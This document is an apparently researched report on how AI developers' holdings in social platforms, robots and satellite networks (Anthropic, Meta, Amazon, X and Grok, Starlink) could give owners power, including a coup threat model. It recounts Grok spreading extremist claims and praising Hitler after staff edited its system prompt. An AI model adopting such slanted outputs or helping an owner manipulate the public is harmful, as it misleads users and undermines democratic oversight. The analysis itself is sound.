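Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At that price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

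None of these shares has a vote. They are Class N shares, which become ordinary voting shares only when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a company of their own, which was projected to have 50.1% of the votes in an earlier version of the prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could in principle convert into more shares, raising its stake to 23.6%, but an ownership cap limits the conversion and Amazon chose not to waive it.

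Alphabet's own accounts support the view that it does not run Anthropic. The accounting method for a stake in an unlisted company depends on whether the investor has "significant influence" over it. At the end of June, Alphabet valued the unlisted stakes that it accounted for as giving it no such influence at $124.3 billion. It said that these consisted mainly of a stake in one company, which was almost certainly Anthropic. However, Alphabet has a reason to report that it lacks significant influence, because competition authorities are more likely to object to an investor that has it.

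Google influences Anthropic mainly as its supplier and sales channel. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that this arrangement gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that they might prioritize their own computing needs or those of its rivals. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

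Google could hurt Anthropic by withholding chips, but doing so would breach a contract and reduce the value of Google's own stake. It also would not let Google tell Anthropic how to train Claude or have Claude work for Google in secret. Anthropic has also spread its dependence by agreeing to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from a third competitor, SpaceX, a sum close to its commitments to Google and Amazon.

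### Meta

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads outright and has put its chatbot, Meta AI, into most of them. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Mark Zuckerberg set up in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, develops the chatbot's models. Wang previously ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. He joined as part of a deal in which Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale.

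The deal didn't give Meta control of Scale, but Meta hired Scale's chief executive, which was arguably what it was paying for. OpenAI and Google, both Scale customers, reportedly cut back their work with the company soon afterwards. They seem to have worried about what Meta might learn about them through Scale, which supplied them with training data.

Meta's most widely sold AI hardware is its smart glasses, which it makes with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban. They have a camera, microphones and speakers, and some have a small display. The wearer can ask Meta AI about whatever is in view. Timothy B. Lee imagined AI directing people through similar cameras and earpieces. But wearers can take the glasses off, so the glasses don't help the AI's owner direct people who don't want to follow its orders.

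Meta formed a team in early 2025 to work on humanoid robots. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, has described a plan to supply software that other manufacturers could license, much as Google supplies Android. If the plan works, Meta could influence many robots without owning a factory, but the manufacturers would decide what else went into the machines. Meta also had a small satellite internet team, which it let Amazon take over in 2021.

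Meta's link to the armed forces is a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company. In May 2025 the two companies announced that they would develop headsets for soldiers that combine Meta's display technology with Anduril's battlefield software. Palmer Luckey, one of Anduril's founders, had sold his virtual-reality company Oculus to Meta, then called Facebook, in 2014. The soldiers who wear the headsets answer to the American government, not to Meta. Meta's holdings therefore give it a very large audience but almost no machines that can move.

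### Amazon, Xiaomi and ByteDance

Amazon owns a satellite internet network called Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), the driverless taxi company Zoox and the robots that move goods around its warehouses. It makes its own AI models, called Nova, but has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with them.

If Amazon wants Claude to run its warehouses, it can buy access like any other customer, and Anthropic can set conditions. Amazon already uses Claude alongside its own Nova models in Alexa+, its home assistant. But it can't order Anthropic to train a model that secretly obeys Amazon's executives. For that, it would need to use Nova or persuade Anthropic's founders. Amazon's stake in Anthropic therefore gives it no additional control over its own machines.

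Xiaomi's range of businesses is closer to that of Musk's group, and a single listed company holds them all. It develops AI models called MiMo, makes phones and household appliances, and has sold electric cars since 2024. It has shown a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and has released models for controlling robots. Its language models help run XiaoAI, the voice assistant in its phones and cars. Unlike Musk's companies, Xiaomi has no satellite network or major social platform. But its founder, Lei Jun, would not have to negotiate with another company's shareholders before using one product's technology in another, as SpaceX must with Tesla's.

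ByteDance develops the Doubao models and owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, as well as TikTok itself in most of the world. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. In January 2026, a new joint venture with mostly American and allied investors took over that business, and ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the venture.

The sale shows that a government can break a tie between an AI developer and a social platform, which supports the last step of the bottleneck argument. But President Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell in August 2020, and the joint venture took over almost five and a half years later. Congress was also acting against a company from a foreign adversary, and it might not move as readily against Meta or SpaceX.

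The size of a stake is a poor guide to control unless one also knows who holds it and what rights come with it. In 2021, for example, a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Alphabet owns a larger percentage of SpaceX and has no comparable right. The terms attached to the shares explain part of the difference in control, but the Chinese state could put pressure on ByteDance even if it owned no shares.

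### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has tried to enter hardware and social media, with little success so far. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, a device company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. In February 2026 it told an American court that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. OpenAI also launched Sora, a social app for sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025, but announced about six months later that it was closing the app.

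OpenAI's experience with robots resembles Alphabet's with SpaceX on a smaller scale. OpenAI invested in the humanoid robot maker Figure in early 2024 and agreed to develop AI models for its robots. OpenAI's shares did not prevent Figure from ending the collaboration a year later and switching to its own models.

Anthropic has even fewer of these holdings. It sells access to Claude and owns no social platform or robot maker. When its researchers tested whether Claude could help people without robotics experience program a robot dog, they used another company's robot. Anthropic's place among the leading developers shows that a company doesn't need such holdings to build excellent AI. For a company like Anthropic, the second step of the bottleneck argument is right at least about the machines.

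### Where each developer's models run

A company that owns a product doesn't necessarily run its own AI in it. Waymo's cars, for example, use driving software that Waymo developed, although Waymo has used a DeepMind model to simulate rare road conditions. An owner can usually add its models later, so an empty cell in the last column matters less for a subsidiary than for a minority stake.

| Developer | Holding | Kind of tie | Do its own models run in it? |
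|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | YouTube and Android | Wholly owned | Yes |
| Alphabet | Waymo | Subsidiary with outside investors | Partly, mainly in simulation |
| Alphabet | Wing | Subsidiary | Wing uses its own flight software |
| Alphabet | Intrinsic and DeepMind's robotics work | Wholly owned | Yes, mostly in other companies' robots |
| Alphabet | Project Suncatcher | Research project with Planet Labs | Planned |
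| Alphabet | SpaceX, about 4% | Minority stake with under 1% of votes | No, SpaceX has Grok |
| Alphabet | Anthropic, 13.4% | Minority stake without votes | No, but Claude uses Google's chips |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads | Wholly owned | Yes, in most of them |
| Meta | Smart glasses | Own product, made with a partner | Yes |
| Meta | Military headsets | Partnership with Anduril | Planned |
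| Amazon | Leo satellites | Wholly owned | No, they carry data |
| Amazon | Zoox | Subsidiary | Zoox uses its own driving software |
| Amazon | Warehouse robots | Wholly owned | Yes, to coordinate their movements |
| Amazon | Anthropic, 14.6% | Minority stake without votes | No |
| Xiaomi | Phones and cars | Wholly owned | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Robots | Wholly owned, mostly prototypes | In research |
| ByteDance | Douyin, and TikTok outside the United States | Wholly owned | Yes |
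| ByteDance | TikTok in the United States, 19.9% | Minority stake | ByteDance licensed its recommendation system |
| OpenAI | io | Subsidiary with no product on sale | Planned |
| Anthropic | No comparable holding | None | Does not apply |

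## Does owning a social platform give an AI developer influence over the public?

Meta reports the largest audience of any AI developer that owns a social platform. It says an average of 3.64 billion people, more than two-fifths of the world's population, used at least one of its main apps each day in September 2026 (Meta, 2026). This figure overstates the audience for its feeds, since some of these people only send private messages on WhatsApp. Google doesn't publish a comparable daily figure for YouTube, and for years has said only that more than 2 billion signed-in people visit each month.

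X is much smaller. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and the Grok chatbot in March 2026. Social Media Today points out that X had claimed 600 million for the previous two years. But X's users are unusually interested in politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which about half of the posts in participants' algorithmic feeds were political. Many politicians and journalists also use X, so its posts often reach people who have never opened the app.

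### How a feed chooses posts

Most large platforms used to show posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Now a recommendation algorithm chooses them by default. X has published much of the code for its main feed, "For You". xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes a process that runs roughly like this:

1. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts by strangers that the user might like.
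2. It filters out posts the user shouldn't see, such as duplicates and posts from blocked accounts.
3. A model built on Grok's design estimates how likely this user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it and so on.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
5. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

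Mehmet Aras, a developer who read the code, adds in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the software also inserts some items after the ranking. The score for each post is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one action and each w is the weight that the company gives that action. X keeps its current weights secret, but Twitter published a set in 2023. According to the file that NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics discusses, a like counted for half a repost, and a reply that the post's author answered counted for 75 reposts.

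Suppose the software has to choose between a holiday photo and a political argument, and only these three actions matter. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply that the author answers | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| Score if the last weight falls from 75 to 40 | 0.124 | 0.100 |

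With the 2023 weights, the argument ranks above the photo, although the user is half as likely to like or repost it. Someone at the company could reverse that order by changing one number, without deleting the argument or even reading it. The argument's author would have no way of knowing why fewer people saw it.

Documents leaked by a former employee in 2021 show that in 2017 Facebook began counting an "angry" reaction as five likes when ranking posts. Its researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero.

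### Where an owner can intervene

Musk says the ranking on X has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. xAI said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", LexisNexis reports. People at the company still choose what to train the model on and how much each predicted action counts, so they could favour a particular side.

Outsiders can't easily check those choices. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the code X released in January 2026 appears to omit the weights, and that X probably uses a specialised model it has not published. Glitchwire reports that the code also lacks various thresholds, age cutoffs and system components. According to PPC Land, Musk promised a new release every four weeks, but X didn't keep a similar promise he made in 2023.

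Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz institute, says that earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. He thinks Musk no longer needs to ask programmers for a right-wing slant, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Wiedemann is persuasive about the loss of transparency, but the slant alone is poor evidence that Musk ordered it, because a model trained to predict engagement would favour angry posts under any owner. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, six years before Musk bought the company.

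The evidence about Musk's own posts is better. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that he was angry because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Biden. About 80 engineers worked on the problem, and according to Platformer they multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Many users then found their feeds full of his posts. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach and said a review of six months of views supported him.

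The code that Twitter published a few weeks later contained a label for posts by Musk, alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. An engineer said the company used the labels only to measure how changes affected each group. Musk said he hadn't known about them, and the company deleted them. Such labels can be used either to measure the effects of changes or to alter how posts are ranked, so the code doesn't show whether the engineer's account was correct.

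In a working paper, Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that engagement with Musk's posts on X rose suddenly in mid-July 2024, when he endorsed Donald Trump for president. Musk's posts then received about 138% more views and 238% more reposts than before. Several other Republican-leaning accounts also gained views, but not likes or reposts. The researchers suspected that X had changed its algorithm. But Musk made the endorsement on the day a gunman shot Trump, and both events would have made people more interested in Musk's posts. Only X has the records that could distinguish between the two explanations.

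An owner can also change who can post and how their posts look. Musk restored Trump's account in November 2022 and suspended several journalists a month later. In April 2023 Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated media", a description it had used for outlets such as Russia's RT. NPR stopped posting in protest. X also sells the blue ticks that Twitter once gave to people whose identity it had checked, and it ranks paying users' replies higher. These interventions are much easier to notice than a new ranking weight, because the people affected usually complain.

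At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could intervene in the same ways and reach a much bigger audience. Meta (2025) told investors that it was combining three major AI systems into one that would run its apps and improve "trillions of recommendations" a day. An owner would then need the cooperation of fewer teams to intervene.

### A chatbot inside the feed

X users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies publicly, so everyone reading the thread sees the answer. A chatbot can also persuade people in private conversations, but its developer doesn't need a social platform for that. About 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

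The simplest way to change Grok's politics is to edit its system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each question. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said a new employee had added it without asking permission, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast getting such an answer when it asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, but didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish the system prompt,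 as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports, and to stop employees from changing it without review. Days later, Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

In July, after Musk complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media, xAI officially added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Within two days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok imitate extremist posts by X users.

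The New York Times later tested Grok on 41 political questions, using successive versions of its published instructions. Between May and July 2025, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Grok had told one user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead.

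xAI maintains that rogue employees made the February and May changes. If so, they did it without retraining the model and apparently without much help, and an owner could do the same with less effort. The blunt changes became public within hours or days because Grok's answers were so odd. A modest shift on tax policy might have gone unnoticed if xAI had not been publishing its prompts by then, and xAI could stop publishing them at any time.

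### What the experiments found

Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the apps and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In another, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

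An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the conclusion many people drew from these results, that feed algorithms hardly matter to politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people finished. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

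The table shows the difference that each switch made, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
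| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take a person from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

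The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 58% fewer posts by news organisations and 27% more by political activists. People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still have seen after turning it off.

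This could explain why turning off the algorithm on either company's platforms had no effect. By the time Guess and colleagues removed it, their participants had been following accounts with its help for years. An experiment that removes the algorithm but keeps those accounts can't measure the algorithm's earlier effects.

There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from people who had kept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The platforms also differ. Critics of the Meta experiments, led by Chhandak Bagchi, pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to show less untrustworthy news, so the participants who kept the algorithm may have seen less of it than usual.

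The key result on X comes from only about 1,200 participants, those who started on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents account for most of the effect, and Democrats' views hardly moved. The study also predates Musk's endorsement of Trump and the Grok-based ranking. It is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions on current events, but its exact numbers shouldn't be applied to X in 2026.

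A second group of researchers changed the ranking themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), recruited 1,256 X users for ten days. They used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved these posts up in some people's feeds and down in others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare a two-point shift to about three years of change in the American population.

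Language models could make it easier for a platform's owner to suppress political views. Older ranking systems relied mostly on what users did, so an owner who wanted to bury criticism of a politician needed keywords or a list of accounts. A language model can sort posts by meaning. Musk said in October 2025 that Grok would read every post on X, more than 100 million a day, to match posts with users' interests. If Grok can do that, it could probably also rank posts by the views they express on a court ruling or a general.

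Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how often people reposted or liked posts. An owner who adjusted feeds this way might see little change in users' behavior and might lose little business.

### Could an owner run a campaign?

None of these experiments tests a deliberate, sustained campaign by an owner. The researchers changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. A real campaign would reach everybody at once, so friends would repeat its claims and newspapers would cover them. That could make the campaign more effective, but it could also fail because somebody is more likely to notice and object when so many people are watching. The experiments lasted between ten days and three months and measured answers to surveys, and the researchers never asked participants to accept a government that had taken power illegally.

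On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Control groups saw either no message or one without the pictures. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, equal to about half a percent of the users involved. Most of these votes came from friends of the people who saw it. Biden won the presidency in 2020 by about 43,000 votes across the three closest states. If a platform's owner showed such a reminder only to one party's supporters, it could decide an election that close. Facebook's reminder was neutral, and nobody has tested a partisan version on this scale.

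Musk has campaigned openly on X several times, with mixed results. In December 2024 he posted more than a hundred times in a day against a bill to fund the US government, and Republican leaders dropped it. But Trump also came out against the bill that day, and many Republicans already disliked it. In June 2025 Musk attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill on X, and Congress passed it within a month. Earlier that year he had spent millions of dollars and posted many times in support of a candidate for Wisconsin's supreme court, who lost by about ten points.

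These cases suggest that an owner's vocal support is much more useful to a politician who is already popular than to one who isn't. We can't learn much from them about the effect of quiet changes to a feed, because Musk campaigned under his own name and may have put off as many people as he persuaded.

### How people can get around a platform

Owning a platform does seem to give an AI developer some of the distribution it would otherwise lack. The owner can quickly reach a large audience and influence what it sees without relying on a newspaper or television station. That may still not be enough to seize power, because in Tom Davidson's account, plotters succeed by convincing soldiers that they have already won, and that claim has to go uncontradicted for a while.

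Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how difficult that has become. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the army was in charge. President Erdoğan then made a video call to a private channel that they hadn't captured. The presenter held the phone up to the camera, and Erdoğan asked people to go into the streets. Huge crowds did, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

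An American owner would face the same problem. Only about a quarter of US adults call social media their main source of news, according to survey figures that Gauthier and colleagues cite. Meta and Google also have very large audiences, and neither has any obvious reason to help Musk. A platform would be more useful for spreading doubt about who was in charge than for persuading the whole country of one story, and doubt might be enough if the plotters only need most soldiers to wait.

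Most users stay on X, although they can leave. Millions of people joined Bluesky, a rival to X, after the 2024 US election, but SpaceX's count of monthly users still rose from 520 million in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026. That count doesn't distinguish people who look once a month from those who look every hour. NPR's web traffic had barely changed six months after it stopped posting on the platform, so at least one news organisation needed it less than most people had assumed.

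Advertisers left in large numbers. X earned $367 million from advertising between April and June 2026, according to Engadget's *We just got our first real look*, about a third of what Twitter earned in the same months of 2022. A separate company that lost two-thirds of its advertising revenue might have to change how it operates or find a new owner. SpaceX took in $4.3 billion from Starlink in the same quarter, so it can afford to keep X running even if the advertisers don't come back. Cross-holdings therefore weaken the commercial pressure on a platform that drives its customers away.

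The best protection against crude manipulation may be that users notice it. In 2023, users noticed almost immediately that Musk's posts were filling their feeds, and when X changed its algorithm in January 2026, people across the political spectrum complained about losing reach. But such complaints are common and hard to interpret, because some people will always believe that a platform is suppressing them. Gauthier and colleagues needed a controlled experiment to measure X's conservative slant in 2023, and their results appeared in a journal two and a half years later.

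Governments differ greatly in how far they can limit a platform owner's influence. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that the constitution's free speech protection covers a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds, so an American owner can probably favour one party legally. The European Union fined X €120 million in December 2025, less than 1% of SpaceX's revenue for the year, partly because X's blue ticks misled users about who had been verified.

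Brazil went much further in August 2024, when a Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and closed its local office. X gave in after about five weeks, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. The judge had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a separate company at the time, to collect what X owed. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers but backed down within days.

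## What power does a satellite network give its owner?

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Starshield is the version it sells to governments and armed forces. Brazil could force Starlink to comply with its demands within days, but Ukraine is in a much weaker position because its army uses both services in combat and SpaceX can restrict them from California.

### How SpaceX controls a connection

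A customer needs a terminal, a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box. The terminal exchanges radio signals with whichever satellite is passing a few hundred kilometres overhead. The satellite sends the data, either directly or by laser through other satellites, down to a ground station connected to the internet by cable. SpaceX can therefore serve a place that has no ground station nearby, even if a war has destroyed the phone masts and cables there.

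Nobody can use the network without SpaceX's permission. Each terminal has to log in, and SpaceX can see where it is and how fast it is moving. That gives the company at least three ways to restrict service:

- It can approve or block individual terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and Russian troops who had been using smuggled ones lost their connections.
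- It can switch off an area. SpaceX's coverage map divides the ground into hexagonal cells, and staff can deactivate the terminals inside them.
- It can set a speed limit, so that a terminal on a truck keeps working while one on a fast drone loses its connection.

All three are changes to software, so they take effect quickly and cost SpaceX almost nothing.

### How big the network is

Starlink ended September 2026 with 13.6 million consumer subscribers in 174 countries and markets and about 11,100 satellites, as Keith reports in *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026). It had about 9,600 satellites in March. These made up 75% of all active manoeuvrable satellites, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which the investor Tunguz quotes on his blog. All other operators together therefore had about 3,200, many of which take photographs or do other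 jobs.

Rival internet networks are much smaller than Starlink. At the end of 2025, OneWeb, owned by the French operator Eutelsat, had about 650 satellites and Amazon's Leo had about 180. Guowang and Qianfan, the two largest Chinese projects, had between 100 and 150 each. They all plan to launch many more, but Starlink added about 1,500 in six months.

SpaceX can grow this fast because it launches its own satellites. It claims to have launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in each year since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX S-1 Decoder (2026), an anonymous website that draws on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's records, supports the claim for 2024, listing 2,179 tonnes for SpaceX, 174 for China and 95 for Russia. Much of SpaceX's total was its own satellites, so the share overstates how much others rely on its rockets. But some do rely on them, including competitors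 such as OneWeb, which had to turn to SpaceX when Russia refused to launch OneWeb's satellites in 2022.

A rival would need rockets as well as satellites to catch up with SpaceX. The company made 113 launches between January and its October results, according to the Russian-language report *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026). One was the first commercial flight of Starship, its new and much larger rocket, which carried 26 satellites of a new type. SpaceX estimates this flight added about ten times as much capacity as a launch of its older Falcon 9.

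### Kherson, 2022

Ukraine began using Starlink soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. In late September, its troops were trying to retake territory around Kherson, in the south. Musk then told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage there, according to three people familiar with the order cited in a July 2025 Reuters investigation that Mint carried. Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this", and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Parts of Donetsk province, further east, also lost service.

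Ukrainian troops suddenly lost communications. Drones watching Russian forces stopped sending pictures, and long-range artillery units could no longer aim properly. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav as a result.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but didn't say what was wrong with it. Musk had written on X that March that Starlink would "never turn off its terminals", as Zadorozhnyy notes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. All of Reuters' main sources are anonymous, and they couldn't establish exactly when Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted, though one of them dated it to 30 September. But the accounts from inside SpaceX match those of people who lost their connections near the front, so the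 report's main points are probably right.

The sources believed Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. A former White House staffer said some senior American officials shared that fear. This makes the order easier to understand, but unlike Musk, those officials worked for an elected president.

The outage spoiled an operation and probably cost lives, but it didn't decide the campaign, since Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson. One source's claim that Musk had taken "the outcome of a war into his own hands" therefore seems too strong.

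People often confuse this episode with another one from the same month, over Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. According to UA.News' *Musk Explained Why He Is Restricting Ukraine's Use of Starlink* (2026), Musk has since added that he would have needed the State Department's permission because American sanctions applied to Crimea. Refusing to start a service is easier to defend than cutting off soldiers who already depend on it, but both decisions limited what Ukraine could attack.

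In October 2022 Musk said he would stop paying for Ukraine's Starlink service, which he said cost about $20 million a month, and asked the Pentagon to pay. The Pentagon confirmed a contract the next year but kept its price and terms secret, according to Novinky's *Pentagon nakupuje služby Starlinku pro Ukrajinu*. In principle, a government contract should have made it harder for Musk to act alone.

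### The slowdown of October 2026

By 2026 Ukraine was using Starshield to control many of its drones. The American government buys the service and gives Ukraine access on largely classified terms, according to UA.News' *Himes may not support SpaceX funding over Starshield disruptions* (2026). On the night of 13 to 14 October, moving terminals began losing their connections. The next day they worked again, but only at speeds up to about 160 km/h. The limit had previously been 400 km/h, according to LB.ua's *Маск заперечив причетність до обмеження швидкості використання Starlink в Україні* (2026), and nobody had warned Ukraine of the change.

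The limit applied to the speed of the drone, not the internet connection. It most affected the medium-range drones that attack Russian supply lines and the fast interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones. Ukrainian commanders reported lost drones and failed missions. President Zelensky said that 2,000 Bars interceptors were out of action, according to UA.News' *The U.S. is preparing an investigation into Musk's activities*.

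The slowdown came during a row between Kyiv and Washington. President Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys pressed Ukrainian officials to stop, and American officials threatened to withhold intelligence about Russian missile launches (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). But Ukraine doesn't use Starlink for the refinery attacks (Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*), so a speed limit could have punished Ukraine for them but couldn't have prevented them.

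American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Trump called Musk on 21 October and asked him to lift the limit. Mint's *Trump called Elon Musk, expressed frustration over Starlink slowdown in Ukraine* reports that service improved the next day. By 24 October Ukraine's defence minister was reporting stable connections above 400 km/h.

### Who gave the order?

The people who should know have contradicted each other. In his first statement, quoted by DNA India, Musk said the decision was the government's. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal then published different accounts within a week, both based on anonymous officials. The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military* summarises the Journal's account and the position of Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Geo News' *Trump presses Musk to ease Starlink restrictions on Ukraine* (2026) gives the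 position of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

| Date | Source | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Musk | The US military "and ultimately POTUS", meaning the president |
| 15 October | Reuters, from two American officials and one Western official | Somebody inside the White House |
| 16 October | Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| 20 October | The Wall Street Journal, from American officials and others | Musk |
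| 20 October | Hegseth | Washington had not cut access, and Kyiv had to comply with the terms of service |
| 21 October | Rubio | Decisions about access to Starlink belong to SpaceX and Musk |

Both newspaper accounts could be true, since someone in the White House may have asked for the slowdown and Musk may have ordered it. UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026) reports that one of the Journal's sources said Musk had contacted several senior officials beforehand, including the president. Other officials insisted he had acted alone. After the news broke, SpaceX and the White House tried to agree on a statement that they had acted together.

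CNN later found the same split, according to Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026). SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some members of Congress that the White House gave the order, while some Trump officials said Musk "went rogue". Each side has an interest in blaming the other.

Part of the confusion may come from the name Starshield, which covers two things. The Pentagon has bought satellites of its own from SpaceX, including some for missile warning and a constellation of spy satellites. Musk's claim that the government owns and controls Starshield fits those. But the service in Ukraine runs on SpaceX's commercial satellites. In a letter to Musk, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described it as a service the government buys under contract, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes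 Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). He added that SpaceX wasn't entitled to change the service unilaterally just because it ran on commercial satellites. SpaceX may well have been able to do so anyway.

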